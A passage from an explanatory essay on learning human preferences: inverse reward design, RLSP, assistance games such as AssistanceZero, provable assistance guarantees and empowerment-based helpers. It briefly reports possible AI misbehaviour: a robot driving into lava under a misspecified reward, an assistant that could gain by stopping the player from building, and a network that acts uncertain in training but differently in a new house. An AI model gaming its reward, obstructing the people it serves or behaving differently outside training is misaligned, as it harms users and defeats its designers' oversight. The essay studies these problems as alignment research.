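A stated reward can be evidence in the same sense. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a designer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. Her reward function works well when she tests the robot on grass and dirt. The robot later comes across lava, which she never thought about, and drives into it because her reward function doesn't penalise lava.

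Their remedy is to ask why she would have chosen that reward function. They assume that a designer is likely to choose a reward function if it leads to good behaviour, by her true reward, in the environment where she tests it:

p(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the resulting behaviour in the test environment)

There was no lava in the tests, so she would have been just as likely to make the same choice whether the true reward penalised lava or ignored it. The robot concludes that it doesn't know what lava is worth. It can then plan cautiously and go around the lava, or ask for help.

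The exact calculation is difficult because the robot has to compare the chosen reward function with every other one the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. The robot works out how it would behave in the test environment under the stated reward, then applies inverse reinforcement learning as if the designer had demonstrated this behaviour β times. The better the robot thinks the designer is at writing reward functions, the larger β is.

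This method and RLSP seem to complement each other. If Alice wrote "1 point per step at the purple door" after trying the robot in a room without vases, inverse reward design leaves the weight on vases uncertain, and the unbroken vase in her actual room then suggests what the weight should be. With the 94% belief from the earlier example, walking through the vase saves two steps but loses more than 8 points on average, so the robot takes the detour. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires little of the space of possible true rewards beyond a prior and a workable way to update it, so a belief from another source could in principle serve as that prior.

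Shah agrees that the two methods look easy to combine, but notes that inverse reward design needs a training environment separate from the real world, whereas RLSP assumes a single complex environment in which people have already been acting. Inverse reward design therefore can't be used for a household robot that has only ever been in Alice's house. For a robot that trains elsewhere, Shah suggests using inverse reward design during training and taking the resulting distribution as the prior for RLSP. He thinks the robot might then do well by maximising the combined reward, without any special caution. The idea is hard to test because the environments that researchers built for inverse reward design have had no people acting in them, so their starting states contain no information about human preferences.

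### Helping to build a house

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in small worlds with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) created a much larger game in a simplified version of Minecraft. A player has the plan of a house and builds it with an assistant that cannot see the plan. There are about 10^400 possible plans and more than 20,000 possible actions. The two share a reward, gaining 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed and losing 1 point for each block wrongly placed or removed.

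Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and it learned to build almost nothing. They explain that early in training it put most of its blocks in the wrong place, so it mainly learned to leave things alone. An assistant can therefore end up favouring the world as it is without having inferred anything from s_0. One fix they tried was to reward the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the player from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

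The new algorithm separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. A neural network predicts the plan and the player's next move, and the assistant uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions. The table shows averages over 1,000 houses that were not in the training data, with a simulated player.

| Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Share built by the assistant |
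|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared their method with imitating people, which is how companies usually begin training AI assistants. One assistant was trained only to predict what players do, and acted when it was confident about the player's next move. It built 2.3% of the house. Further training to copy an expert helper raised this to 2.9%. With the same simulated player, the assistance-game version built 26.0% and saved the player about 66 of 245 actions.

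It also reduced the number of actions that real players needed, and they rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. In one session it had built the walls one block too high. When the player removed a single block, it removed the rest of the row. Similarly, if Alice pushed back one of six chairs that her robot had moved, the robot would have to put back the other five.

These results support learning during a task more than learning from the starting state. The assistant's first belief came from a collection of other houses, not from a world the player had already arranged. Wrong blocks are also easy to remove, so the game has nothing like the vase, which can't be repaired once broken.

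### How good must the model of the person be?

The assistant has to predict how people behave, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models for doing so. Two assumed that players choose roughly the best actions for their goal. One of these, which was close to the noisily rational model that RLSP uses, finished 96% of a house in five minutes, whereas real players finished 42%. It also predicted individual moves poorly. For the rest of their work, they chose a model that combined planning with imitation of five people over 18 building sessions, and it finished 44% in five minutes.

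A robot that forms its first belief about what Alice wants from the state of a room can go wrong if it misjudges how fast she works. If it thinks she works more than twice as fast as she does, it will expect her to have finished everything she cares about, and it will take half-done jobs as evidence that she doesn't care about them. Jeon and colleagues caution that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

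Observing more of the world can help a robot infer what people want. The host of TalkRL asked Shah about things such as hunger and dirty dishes, which exist although nobody wants them. Shah replied that a robot able to see the whole world would also notice the lorries and cargo ships that carry food, and would conclude that people care about eating. But it might also infer from the size of aid budgets that Western countries care only a little about hunger elsewhere. Shah thinks this may be an accurate reading of what those countries do, though perhaps not what we would want a machine to learn. In an assistance game, the robot could weigh what people say about hunger against that initial belief, if its model allows for people failing to act on what they value.

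### What an assistant can guarantee

Another common objection is the amount of computation required. Finding the best joint plan is extremely hard in a general game where each of two partners has private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that assistance games are much easier because only θ is private, but they remain difficult. Laidlaw and colleagues addressed this difficulty by using trained predictions, which work well in practice but come with no guarantee.

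*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a simpler game. In each of T rounds, the person sees her current preference and takes an action. The assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive a reward. During play, they have to work out a shared code that lets the assistant infer what she wants from her actions, which must also be useful in themselves. Even with only ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion joint plans.

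Their algorithms run in a reasonable time, and their total reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed joint plan would have achieved. Over T rounds, the shortfall from that share grows no faster than about T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero, although halving it can take 16 times as many rounds. If the two partners agree beforehand on how to translate sequences of her actions into policies for the assistant, four times as many rounds are enough. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

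The proof suggests that the person should change her strategy rarely and the assistant should adapt quickly. But it requires her to follow an algorithm too, which Alice won't do. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, whereas Alice's robot never sees her reward. The person's preferences may change between rounds, but not in response to what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that there are basic limits to what anyone can achieve without that condition. Nothing carries over from one round to the next except what the partners have learned. A broken vase would be whole again in the next round, so the guarantee doesn't cover irreversible mistakes, which matter most here.

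Deep learning raises a different problem, because engineers select a neural network for how it behaves in training and cannot directly require it to represent its uncertainty. The network might act like an uncertain assistant in training but behave quite differently in a new house. Laidlaw and colleagues partly address this, since their network has a separate output for its prediction of the plan, which an engineer can inspect. However, the assistant did just as well when it acted on the network's first choice without searching, so a designer can't assume that it uses this prediction when it acts.

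### Questions that people find worth answering

A robot that asks about every household object would be too much trouble to use. Jeon and colleagues propose that it should choose the kind of feedback it expects to be most informative, after allowing for the human time each kind takes. In their experiments, demonstrations were the best choice at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons between two options became better later, for fine-tuning.

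An informative question isn't always useful, though. In the example with five collection days, Alice's answer would give the robot about one bit of information, as much as a coin toss. Nearly all of that information is about whether she likes the box or is indifferent to it, and the robot would leave the box alone in either case. In an assistance game, an answer is valuable only to the extent that it improves the robot's actions, so this question is worth just 0.07 points.

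People may also misunderstand why the robot is asking. According to *Here's What I've Learned*, people often find a robot's most efficient questions arbitrary and misleading, because they take the questions as a sign of what the robot has and hasn't learned. If Alice's robot asked whether to smash the vase, she might reasonably switch it off, even if the question was an efficient way to settle the last 6% of its doubt.

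The agent can often learn without asking questions. The Minecraft assistant could not ask the player anything, so it could only watch, build and see what the player undid. This works well when people can easily undo mistakes, but not when a mistake would be hard to reverse, as with a box that the refuse collectors are about to take.

### Helping without inferring a reward

Some researchers have the robot try to increase a person's empowerment instead of inferring a reward. Empowerment measures how much the person's present actions affect what happens later. *AvE* (2020) took this approach because a person's goal is often hard to infer, and *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* extended it to larger problems.

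Empowerment is the mutual information between a person's action and the states that follow. Suppose Alice is in a hallway with four doors and is equally likely to try any of them. If each leads to a different room, her choice determines which of the four rooms she ends up in, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If a box blocks two of the doors, trying either of those leaves her in the hallway, and the mutual information falls to 1.5 bits. A robot designed to increase her empowerment will therefore move the box out of the way, without knowing where she wants to go or why the box is there.

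Such a robot has no built-in preference for s_0, but it would still usually spare the vase, because once the vase is broken, Alice can no longer choose to have it whole. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) reports that its method did better than earlier methods in a grid world with obstacles and also worked in Overcooked, a game in which two players cook together.

The same paper proves that, over a long enough horizon, greater empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the average reward of a noisily rational person. The proof assumes that she can eventually reach every state, which is no longer true once something has broken for good. It also assumes that her possible rewards are spread evenly over all the states, so she is as likely to want the chairs on the ceiling as on the floor. People's wishes are not spread so evenly, which is why the state of a room is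 useful evidence of what they want.

People also limit their own options on purpose. If Alice has locked the biscuits in a cupboard and given the key to a neighbour, a robot designed to give her more control over her surroundings has a reason to fetch the key. A robot that bases its first belief about her preferences on the state of the house can infer that she may want the cupboard locked, and ask her before opening it.
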